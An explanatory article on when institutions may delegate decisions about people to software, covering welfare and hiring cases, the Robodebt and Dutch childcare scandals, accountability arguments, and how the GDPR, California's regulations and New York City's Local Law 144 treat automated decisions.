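# Limits on algorithmic decision-making in churches, government agencies and companies

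## What it means to delegate a decision to an algorithm

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to help officials and managers make them. Such software, usually called an algorithmic decision system, can be anything from a short list of fixed rules to a model trained on millions of past cases. Government agencies use these systems to check benefit claims, and companies use them to sift job applicants. Churches could use them too, since they also hire staff, hand out aid and keep records on their members. Some institutions and legislatures have limited what the software may do.

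An institution delegates a decision when it lets software do work that would otherwise require a person's judgment. People still choose the software, set its criteria and decide what score triggers action. Huq (2020) therefore argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that disputes about machine decisions are about when people take part, since they nearly always do at some stage. The applicant, however, no longer has a person look at her particular case.

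### One application, step by step

Suppose a warehouse worker applies to her state for help buying food after her employer cuts her hours. She fills in a form and uploads phone photos of her pay stubs and lease. In many offices, a caseworker still retypes the figures. FedScoop's *AI can help government work better*, an opinion article, describes software that identifies each document, extracts the facts, checks them against the program's rules and flags only the files that need a person's judgment. Parts of this already exist. Officials in King County, Washington, estimate that a pilot tool for removing personal information from property-tax applications cuts the work on each from 30 minutes to under five seconds. These steps can affect the decision even though they look clerical. If the software reads a monthly wage of $1,180 as $1,780, every later step uses the wrong income.

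Next the system may give the application a score that represents something the agency wants to know, such as the chance that the file contains a mistake. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states face financial penalties if their food-aid programs make too many payment errors, and that they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications before benefits go out. For a job application, the score might come from a skills test or a comparison of the résumé with the job description.

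Once the agency has scores, it can rank its files and send staff to the top of the list. In this process, called *case selection*, software chooses whom an institution will investigate, review or interview before any formal decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for closer review. The department says its staff will always decide the selected cases, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. But selection itself burdens claimants, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the practice, found that only 21 percent of these reviews identify a payment error. In hiring, selection can decide the outcome. If software passes the fifty top-ranked résumés to the interview stage, the applicant ranked fifty-first loses the job without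 anyone formally rejecting her.

Software provides *decision support* when it gives a score, ranking or recommendation to the person who decides. A caseworker, for example, might see a recommendation to refuse and then make up her own mind. A *fully automated decision* takes effect without a person considering the individual case, as when the system issues the refusal itself.

Harder cases fall between these two. A caseworker with two hundred recommendations to clear in a morning may approve them all without reading them. In *Minding the machine*, an analysis of the European Union's first rule on the subject, Bygrave (2000) argues that such decisions are solely automated in substance, even when they formally carry a person's name, because nobody actively assessed the result before it became official. *Human review* is a person's examination of a system's output, with the power to change it.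 It counts as *meaningful human involvement* only if the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result.

Official definitions of automated decisions differ. Canada's federal government calls a decision "partially automated" whenever a system contributes to it. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes in that category both cases where an officer reads a system's summary while making the decision and cases where the system makes a final decision that an officer then reviews. A rule about "automated decisions" can therefore cover most of the steps described here or just one of them, depending on who wrote it.

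The agency must now tell the applicant its decision. Software can draft the letter, but a careless design can leave out the reason. Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, was receiving eight hours of state-assisted help a day in 2016 when that was cut to five. In Context's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans*, she recounts that the only explanation she got was that a nurse's computer had made the decision. A decision explained this way is hard to contest because the person has no stated fact to correct.

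The last step is appeal, which is ordinarily a human review after the decision has taken effect. The warehouse worker sends in a legible pay stub and asks an official to look again. Applicants have begun to delegate at this step too. Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* describes how its writer asked an AI agent, a program that carries out a chain of tasks by itself, whether his home was in the right band for council tax, the British local property tax. The agent reported that his band was higher than all his neighbors' and proposed next steps. He stopped it, but judged that it would otherwise have researched, written and submitted an appeal for about 12 pence. Benefit appeals to the Department for Work and Pensions have risen by more than 60 percent since the first AI tools for benefit claimants appeared in 2022, though the timing alone does not prove the tools caused the rise.

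### Rules written by people and models learned from data

Systems used at the same step of this process can work quite differently. In a rule-based system, people write down the criteria. Some rules copy the law, such as a requirement that applicants be 18 or older. Others are based on the hunches of experienced staff, such as that a file deserves a second look if the address has changed three times in a year. In both cases, an official can find the rule that caused the system to flag a file and the person who approved that rule.

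With machine learning, people supply examples and a computer works out the criteria. An agency might have 50,000 old applications, each marked with whether an auditor later found an error. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those past results as closely as possible. The model might detect that errors are common among applicants with both irregular wages and a recent move, and combine that pattern with hundreds of weaker ones. For the warehouse worker's file, it might return a score of 0.31. If managers have set the system to send every score above 0.30 to review, she gets a review.

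In that example, people chose what to predict, which old files to use and where to set the cutoff. No one chose how much weight the model gives a recent move, and perhaps no one can give a reason for that weight except that it fit the data. The old files can also carry old habits into the new system. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, earlier tools at the Department for Work and Pensions disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK claimants.

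Huq considers learned models feasible for decisions that institutions make in high volume and with enough historical data to support useful predictions. Welfare, hiring and bail decisions fit that description, but many trials do not. He adds that an employer should not use a machine to evaluate workers if nothing measurable tracks good performance in their job.

Canada's directive applies to systems that replace or assist human judgment, whether or not they use learned models. It covers rules that staff wrote from their own experience, but not a system that merely enforces a minimum age set by regulation.

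Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let institutions delegate more kinds of work. Older scoring models typically needed data in tidy columns and returned one kind of answer, whereas a language model can read letters, leases and policy manuals and respond in ordinary prose. It can therefore do reading, summarizing and explaining that used to require a clerk. The US Social Security Administration has connected one to a searchable store of its policy documents. Staff type a question and get an answer with links to the underlying policy, and frontline employees use it daily, the agency's AI chief says in MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*. Nava Labs, which builds tools for benefits offices, tested a similar assistant with 125 caseworkers. It found that the assistant improved the accuracy of their decisions by about 40 percent, with larger gains in complex cases, according to ExecutiveBiz's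 *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers*. The company's toolkit can also fill in application forms for a caseworker to check.

These tools may never produce a score or a recommendation. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's second child can still decide her case, which is one reason to count summaries as a form of decision support. Agents go further because they can take a file through several steps in a row. Brian Peltier, the Social Security official, considers them ready for use but warns that they are "nondeterministic" and may do unexpected things, so agencies have to keep testing them after launch. More than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots with agents, but fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*.

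### Where limits come from and what forms they take

A rule that a person must make the final decision can appear in an institution's own policy, a contract or a statute, and how binding it is depends on which. Canada's directive is a policy that the government set for about 97 of its own institutions, and a department that cannot meet a requirement may ask an internal review board for an exception. A church or company that writes such a rule for itself can likewise amend it. A contract term binds an institution because it agreed to the term, usually in exchange for something. For example, a software supplier might license a hiring tool on condition that the employer never rejects anyone without human review. If the employer breaks that promise, the supplier can object, but the rejected applicant is not a party to the contract and will often have no claim under it. Law applies whether or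 not the institution agrees. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It covers companies and many public bodies, and breaches can bring fines in the millions of euros.

Restrictions also differ in what they require. The strictest ban the use of software for a given purpose. Others create a reserved decision, which only a person may make, though software may be allowed to assist. France adopted both kinds in *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978*: courts could not base any judgment of a person's conduct on automated profiles, while agencies and private bodies could use such profiles but could not rely on them alone. Other rules permit the software but impose duties that increase with the stakes. Canada, for example, grades systems from impact level I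 to IV after an impact assessment, a documented study of how a system could affect people. Appeal rights also permit the software but let the affected person contest the result. The French Act included an early version, a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results used against one. Finally, a rule can assign responsibility by naming the person or body that must explain the decision and repair any harm.

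### Origins of the idea

Histories of the subject also usually start with the French Act. *France* (Lanna, 2026), a legal survey, dates the country's first standards for public algorithms to it. The Act grew out of a scandal over SAFARI, a government project to link the state's files on every citizen through a single identifier. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the Act's drafting. The government's 1976 draft restricted automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and the legislature extended the restriction to private bodies. A 1977 parliamentary report conceded that human decisions are fallible too, but warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The warning was mostly about the future and was made with American "crime coefficients" in mind. The same Act let churches keep computerized records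 of their members without supervision by the new data protection commission.

Few countries copied the French rule until 1995, when an EU directive obliged every member state to adopt a version of it. By then, the European Commission worried that people would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective results. Huq finds that neither the French rule nor the 1995 one had much effect in practice. The regulation of 2018 replaced the directive with a rule that applies directly.

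A better-known statement of the idea comes from a page usually described as an IBM training slide from 1979. According to the page, a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The evidence for its origin is thin. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a February 2017 Twitter post by a user who said that it came from internal IBM training in 1979 and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and found no copy, but this may mean little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud), an article on IBM's website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but cites no document. *Beyond Accountability* (Davies, 2025) calls the slogan "hard to definitively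 track down".

The best evidence that the page is genuine is physical. In the Metabunk forum thread *A computer must not be allowed to make an administrative or executive decision*, a contributor collected photographs of further pages and a transcription of text showing through the paper. One passage, under the heading "The Computer Mandate", lists the computer's accountability as "none whatsoever". The contributor judged the page more likely to be from an internal training document than an elaborate hoax, and that seems right. But only one person's word supports the year and the link to IBM, and a handout would not show that IBM adopted the principle as company policy. The contributor rejected the principle itself, arguing that whoever delegates authority to a computer is accountable.

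## Reasons for restricting delegation, and the case against

Keeping a decision for people usually means higher wage costs and longer waits, so an institution needs a reason to do it. Defenders of limits on delegation give four: a person must answer for a judgment, some judgments need understanding or mercy, software repeats one mistake across thousands of cases, and delegation moves power to the people who build the software. These reasons support different rules, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

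### Someone has to answer for a judgment

The supposed IBM page states this argument in one line, and Matthias develops it at length in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the premise that we can fairly hold someone responsible only for what she controls, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With ordinary machines, it is easy to tell who had control. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and if she runs it as described, she accepts responsibility for the results. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

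Machines that keep learning after they are sold make it harder to assign blame. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The building's staff did not tell the elevator to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines and will have to face the gap. He is less worried about rule-based programs, which people can inspect and correct.

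He also rejected the idea of having an expert check each of a machine's decisions and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need a machine that came with an expert. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist.

The usual reply is that the people who choose and configure a system can answer for it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" and divides responsibility among designers, who choose how the system works, deployers, who choose where to use it, and operators, who must check its output. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) similarly divides responsibility for AI agents between their users and developers. Matthias nearly concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

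This reply seems right for most of the systems that agencies and employers use. A benefits agency's model does not usually change on its own overnight, and managers chose what it predicts and where to set the cutoff. They could not have foreseen the warehouse worker's score of 0.31, but they knew the model would be wrong about some people and could have estimated how many.

The reply doesn't address the reasons for individual decisions. A manager can explain why the agency bought the model and what error rate she accepted, but she often can't explain why it flagged a particular applicant. If applicants have a right to a reason in their own case, then either a person must have considered the case or the model must be simple enough for people to follow. So the argument supports a duty to give reasons more directly than it supports a rule that people must decide.

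The gap may also widen as institutions hand work to teams of AI agents. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability in mixed groups of people and AI agents is impossible under certain formal conditions. The proof doesn't establish whether a given office meets those conditions. Accountability looks easier to maintain in an office with one scoring model and one cutoff than in a chain of agents passing files to each other.

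The Catholic Church also argues that someone needs to answer for a judgment, in paragraphs 102 to 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching) about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Leo returned to the theme on October 30, 2026, in a speech to AI scientists at the Vatican that repeated many of the encyclical's main points, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*. He said that machines are "tools, not persons" and that giving them legal personhood would leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity" (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

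Matthias thinks that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed, while Leo thinks that the humans who make these systems are to blame and that treating the machine as an agent helps them avoid it. If Leo is right, the main danger is that people will evade blame, and an institution can do a lot to prevent that by naming a responsible person in advance. Leo asked for remedies of this kind: shared standards, independent oversight, and ways to examine and challenge decisions and repair the harm they cause.

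### Judgments that need understanding or mercy

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. It disturbed him that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his sense, is calculation, which a program can do once someone has fixed the aim and the rules. Choosing takes judgment about which aims matter, and he thought this judgment depends on having lived a human life.

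If a church runs a few low-rent apartments, software can decide which family on the waiting list has the lowest income. But if a tenant has missed two months' rent because she paid for her brother's funeral, whether to forgive the debt is a choice. The church has to weigh her grief against fairness to the other tenants and its own need for the money, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

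Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the same decision as a good judge, but he thought it would do so on grounds no person should accept. His objection concerns who is entitled to judge a person, not what computers of the 1970s could do, so it still applies now that a language model can read the tenant's letter, write a kind answer and recommend forgiveness. The objection that software misses the point of such letters, by contrast, grows weaker every year. Leo made a claim similar to Weizenbaum's in October, when he said that AI systems do not know "from within" what love, work or friendship mean, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*.

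But people grant mercy unevenly. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants while another in the same court granted it to 88 percent. For many of those applicants, the judge they were assigned plausibly mattered more than anything they said. Officials also tend to sympathize with people who explain themselves well or remind them of someone they know. If a church wrote down its grounds for forgiving rent and had software apply them, a shy tenant would do as well as an eloquent one.

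Defenders of human judgment can answer that this is a reason to guide officials, for example with written criteria and a second opinion on refusals, and that written grounds for leniency cover only the situations that the people who wrote them thought of. Both points are fair, but an institution that lets only people grant leniency and never checks who receives it protects its officials' freedom more than its applicants.

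The argument is most persuasive for decisions about making an exception in someone's favor, and much less so for routine work. It suggests a rule that software may grant requests that plainly meet the criteria, but only a person may refuse a request. Churches also have pastoral reasons for leaving some judgments to people.

### One faulty rule, thousands of people

A caseworker who misunderstands a rule harms the people whose cases she handles, but the same misunderstanding in software can harm everyone in the program before anybody notices. Two welfare scandals are the standard examples.

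Australia's Robodebt scheme, which went nationwide in 2016, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. The law based benefits on income in each two-week period, but the tax office held only annual totals, so the scheme spread each person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year, her earnings came to A$1,000 every two weeks, so she appeared to have hidden that amount in each period she was on benefits. The agency wrote to people like her and asked them to explain. If they did not reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, it treated the average as their actual income and demanded repayment.

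Staff had carried out about 20,000 such reviews a year before the automated scheme, which could start about that many in a week. In 2021, the federal court judge who approved a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it.

The software calculated correctly, but officials had chosen to treat an average as evidence. The royal commission that reported in 2023 found that they went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was not consistent with the law. Staff had sometimes used averages before automation, but they had also often asked the employer for pay records. Under the new scheme, the person accused had to get those records. People were to blame for the rule, and automation made it easy to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people without checking.

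The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a more sophisticated system, but the software arguably mattered less. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance toward childcare in advance and later reclaims any excess. From 2013, it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring files by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they were not told why the model had picked a file.

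If the authority found a fault, such as a missing document or a small contribution the parents had not paid, it often demanded the entire year's allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and later counts were higher. Families lost homes and jobs, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Here the model selected cases, and it made suspicion fall more heavily on foreigners. The ruin came from all-or-nothing recovery, a policy set by people. The country's highest administrative court upheld that policy until 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges. Many of the families also came under suspicion when people investigated childminding agencies without using the model.

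Someone who favors automation could draw the opposite lesson, because one bad rule in software is easier to find and fix than the separate misunderstandings of a thousand caseworkers. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the people affected and repay them. That would have been nearly impossible if each debt had come from a different officer's mistake.

That is true, but the institution has to check for errors. Members of an Australian appeals tribunal ruled in 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings or change its method, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Human review is not a sure remedy either, since the Dutch authority had people reviewing the flagged files all along. The two scandals make a better case for legal checks before launch, small trials and a duty to stop when appeals keep succeeding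 than for requiring a person to sign off on each decision.

### Who gains power and who loses skill

When an institution licenses a system, the supplier makes choices that used to belong to the institution, such as what counts as a good employee. The Houston school district, for example, rated its teachers with scores from the software company SAS, which kept the method secret. Teachers sued, and the district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores. It still had the formal power to dismiss teachers, but it couldn't say whether the scores behind a dismissal were correct. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward.

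Institutions can also lose the ability to do the work themselves. If software handles the ordinary cases for ten years, new staff never learn on them, and eventually nobody in the office can tell when the software is wrong. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. The share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying because the drop appeared within months and among experienced doctors.

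Weizenbaum described a related problem in 1976. He observed that many programmers patch a large program until no one understands the whole, and that organizations go on relying on it anyway. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar loss of understanding on a larger scale. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his prediction that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science.

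One objection is that institutions have always depended on outsiders. A parish hires an accountant and a city hires engineers to do work they could not do themselves. Automation may even return power to the right people. A clerk with wide freedom to refuse in effect makes the policy, so software that applies the rules as written can give the legislature what it voted for.

This second point works well for rules that an agency's own staff write and can read, but badly for a licensed model that the agency can't inspect. The parish can get a second accountant to check the books, but Houston could not get its scores checked in the same way. The argument therefore gives an institution good reason to insist on access to the system and a way to leave the supplier, and to keep some staff deciding cases by hand even when that is slower, though it doesn't show that people must decide every case.

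### The case for delegating more

Critics of these limits point out that human decisions do harm too, and that people tend to overlook this harm because it is familiar. Their first complaint is inconsistency. Two applicants with the same facts should get the same answer, and with people they often don't. A fixed scoring model returns the same score for the same inputs every time. (Language models may not, so this advantage is smaller for the newest systems.)

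Delay also does harm, because a family that waits six weeks for food aid goes without it in the meantime, even if the eventual decision is correct. Human review costs money too. If a program receives 100,000 applications a year and a person spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time employees, who could otherwise help people with their forms or look into the hardest cases.

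The most serious objection to restricting delegation is that people may make more mistakes than software. Suppose people wrongly refuse 8 percent of eligible applicants and software would wrongly refuse 5 percent. Among 100,000 eligible people, a rule that reserves the decision for humans denies aid to 3,000 more than the software would. No one can identify these 3,000, because no one knows what the software would have decided in each case, so no one lobbies for them. Whether people or software make fewer mistakes depends on the task. But where the software is clearly better, anyone who wants to keep people in charge should have to explain what benefit justifies the extra mistakes.

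*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports an ambitious version of this view from within the AI industry. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. They draw a comparison with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer.

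The comparison is only partly convincing. Crashes are easy to count and nearly everyone agrees that fewer are better, but wrongful refusals are hard to count because many people never appeal, and reasonable officials can disagree about whether a refusal was wrong. The argument is therefore strong for tasks such as detecting payment errors, where an auditor can later establish the truth, but weak for judging whether a couple would make good adoptive parents.

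An average error rate can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose the 5 percent of cases the software gets wrong mostly involve people with irregular wages. If every agency and employer buys the same model, the same people lose out everywhere, whereas someone who meets one unsympathetic official may get a better one next time.

### The dispute of November 2026

This disagreement became a public quarrel among AI companies in late 2026. On November 25, Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. A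 2024 essay of his described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Anthropic's rivals had already begun to defend human control, without naming the company. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI called a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency and control "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

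Anthropic disputed this account. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks government by AI should be ruled out for the same reason.

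He treated automating specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as a separate matter on which he has mixed views. He named limits even there, saying that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human agency while selling much the same products. Axios told Castro that it stood by the report it had published.

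Most of the remarks that Mills quotes do concern tasks, so "surrendering free will" describes them poorly. The passage about distributing resources is harder to read as being about a task, though Amodei offered it as one possibility and added that the AI's criteria could derive from human values. His denial is about his own views and does not settle what some of his employees believe.

The distinction between governing and performing a task is the more useful part of the exchange for churches, agencies and companies, because many of their decisions involve both. Checking a pay stub is only a task. Refusing someone food aid is also a task, since software can do it from start to finish, but it is an act of government too when a state agency does it. If legitimacy matters more than efficiency, as Amodei says, a low error rate isn't enough to justify automating the refusal. The public would also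 need to have approved the arrangement through its representatives and be able to reverse it. A company that automates its hiring has no comparable duty to voters, so this argument restricts it less.

Pope Leo bases his limits on what a decision affects. In August 2026 he told a group of public administration specialists that entrusting decisions about human life to machines was a serious problem, according to Gulf Coast Catholic's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Entrusting Human-life Decisions to Machines*. In the October speech he went further, saying that "certain decisions must never be delegated", namely those affecting life, freedom and the use of force.

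Taken literally, his wording reserves all of these decisions for people. But Leo explained the principle by saying that such decisions must remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human oversight, and a system that acted first could meet that standard if a competent person reviewed the result. His examples were a person who ends up on a target list and one whose name is entered in a border control database. Both are closer to case selection than to a final decision, so a rule that reserved only the final decision for people would miss them.

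## Which decisions a policy covers

A restriction on automated decisions usually applies only if software played a large enough part in the decision. If the software's part falls below that threshold, the rule does not protect an applicant, even if the software misread her file. Three laws that apply to hiring set different thresholds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", California's privacy regulations cover technology that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" it.

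Suppose a company receives 500 applications for a warehouse manager job. A model trained on past hires ranks the applications. A recruiter reads the top 10 files, but nobody opens the other 490. The recruiter then invites four people to interview and has the system send everyone else a rejection.

### One ranking under three laws

Article 22 of the GDPR has three conditions, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023): a decision about an individual, made by automated processing alone, with legal or similarly significant effects on that individual. The 490 rejections probably meet all three. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The company might reply that the recruiter chose to stop at ten, but she did so without knowing anything about the person in eleventh place.

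If she formed her own view of the six people whose files she read and turned down, Article 22 doesn't apply to their rejections, even though they applied for the same job and went through the same software.

According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects the 490 applicants whether or not they object. The company would need to show that an exception applies, such as an applicant's explicit consent.

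The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted its regulations in July 2025, and businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the part on automated decisions. Under the regulations, technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making if a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that involvement means a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Nobody did any of this for the 490, so the regulations would cover their rejections, but probably not the rejections of the six.

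Businesses had asked the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to exempt "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. The agency refused, replying in *FSOR Appendix B*, a table of public comments and responses, that its requirements would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. A company would therefore struggle to argue that using the software to cut 500 candidates to 10 is only a search.

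California's regulations exclude many employers. The employment law firm Littler notes that small employers and non-profit organizations need not comply. A church that ranked the same 500 people with the same software would therefore usually have no obligations to them under the regulations.

Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of hiring tools, notice to applicants and a chance for them to request another method, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The law covers tools that substantially assist a decision, even if a person still makes it. That threshold sounds much wider than the other two, but the department that enforces the law narrowed it in a 2023 rule. A tool meets it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a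 conclusion reached on other grounds.

The recruiter ignored the 490 only because of the ranking, so Local Law 144 applies if the job is in the city. The law applies to the tool as a whole, so the company must notify every applicant who lives in the city, including any of the ten whose files the recruiter read. If a manager had instead written a simple rule that dropped everyone without a forklift license, the law probably wouldn't apply, since it covers only tools based on machine learning, statistics and similar techniques. The GDPR and California's regulations have no such limit.

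All three laws therefore cover the 490 applicants whose files went unread. Their coverage differs if the recruiter reads every file. Suppose she spends several minutes on each of the 500 files and can overrule the software, but company policy gives the ranking 40 percent of the final mark, experience 30 and the cover letter 30. Local Law 144 covers this process because the ranking counts for more than any other criterion, but California's regulations don't because a competent person reviewed each file. It is uncertain whether the GDPR covers it.

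Earlier drafts of California's rules covered decisions that people made with help from an algorithm. In 2023, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) proposed to include any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review. A March 2024 draft still included systems that produced a score a human reviewer used as a "primary factor" (CPPA, 2024). The agency later limited the definition to decisions without human involvement, which it called a higher-risk use, and said the change would simplify implementation and be consistent with other jurisdictions. It also removed insurance and criminal justice from its list of significant decisions.

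A broad definition burdens institutions less if it triggers few requirements. California's Government Code section 11546.45.5 covers systems that "assist or replace" discretionary decisions, but it is mainly used to list the high-risk systems that state agencies use. The GDPR covers a narrower set of decisions but nearly bans them. A comparison of two policies should therefore consider both which decisions they cover and what they require.

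### When the score is the decision

The uncertainty under the GDPR comes largely from a case about credit. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept secret how it weighted each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the authority. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

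In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on December 7, 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself count as a decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' main reason, which was that treating the score as only a preparatory step would create a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation from the bank, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. SCHUFA knew, but wouldn't have had to explain it because it wouldn't have made the decision.

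The ruling affects hiring because many employers license their ranking software. If a supplier scores the 500 applicants and the employer draws strongly on the scores, the supplier may be making decisions under Article 22. The employer may not avoid Article 22 by having a person review the scores. If a loan officer approves whatever the score indicates, for example, the score still determines the outcome.

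The court did not put a figure on "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A bank that refuses 98 percent of low scorers is clearly covered, while one that refuses 60 percent might not be. For the recruiter who reads all 500 files and gives the ranking 40 percent of the mark, the best evidence of how strongly she relies on the ranking would be how often she departs from it. But if she agreed with the software 95 percent of the time, she might be deferring to it, or the software might usually be right. Someone would have to look at a sample of her decisions to find out which.

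### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act's provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of guidance and findings from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, quotes the new threshold, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO thinks this confirms its existing guidance, which required a person to be actively involved rather than just rubber-stamping the decision.

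The larger change is that a British company may now make most fully automated decisions that meet the threshold without fitting them into one of the old exceptions, as long as it provides safeguards. ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) describes the Act as making it "more straightforward" for firms to automate decisions without human involvement. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, which includes health, ethnicity and religious belief. A British church that let software assess people partly on their faith would still need something like the old exceptions. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

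The European Commission proposed a similar loosening in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. The workers' lobby AK Europa (2026) objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. One amendment would have confirmed that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision. This matters a good deal for hiring, where a person could nearly always have made the decision.

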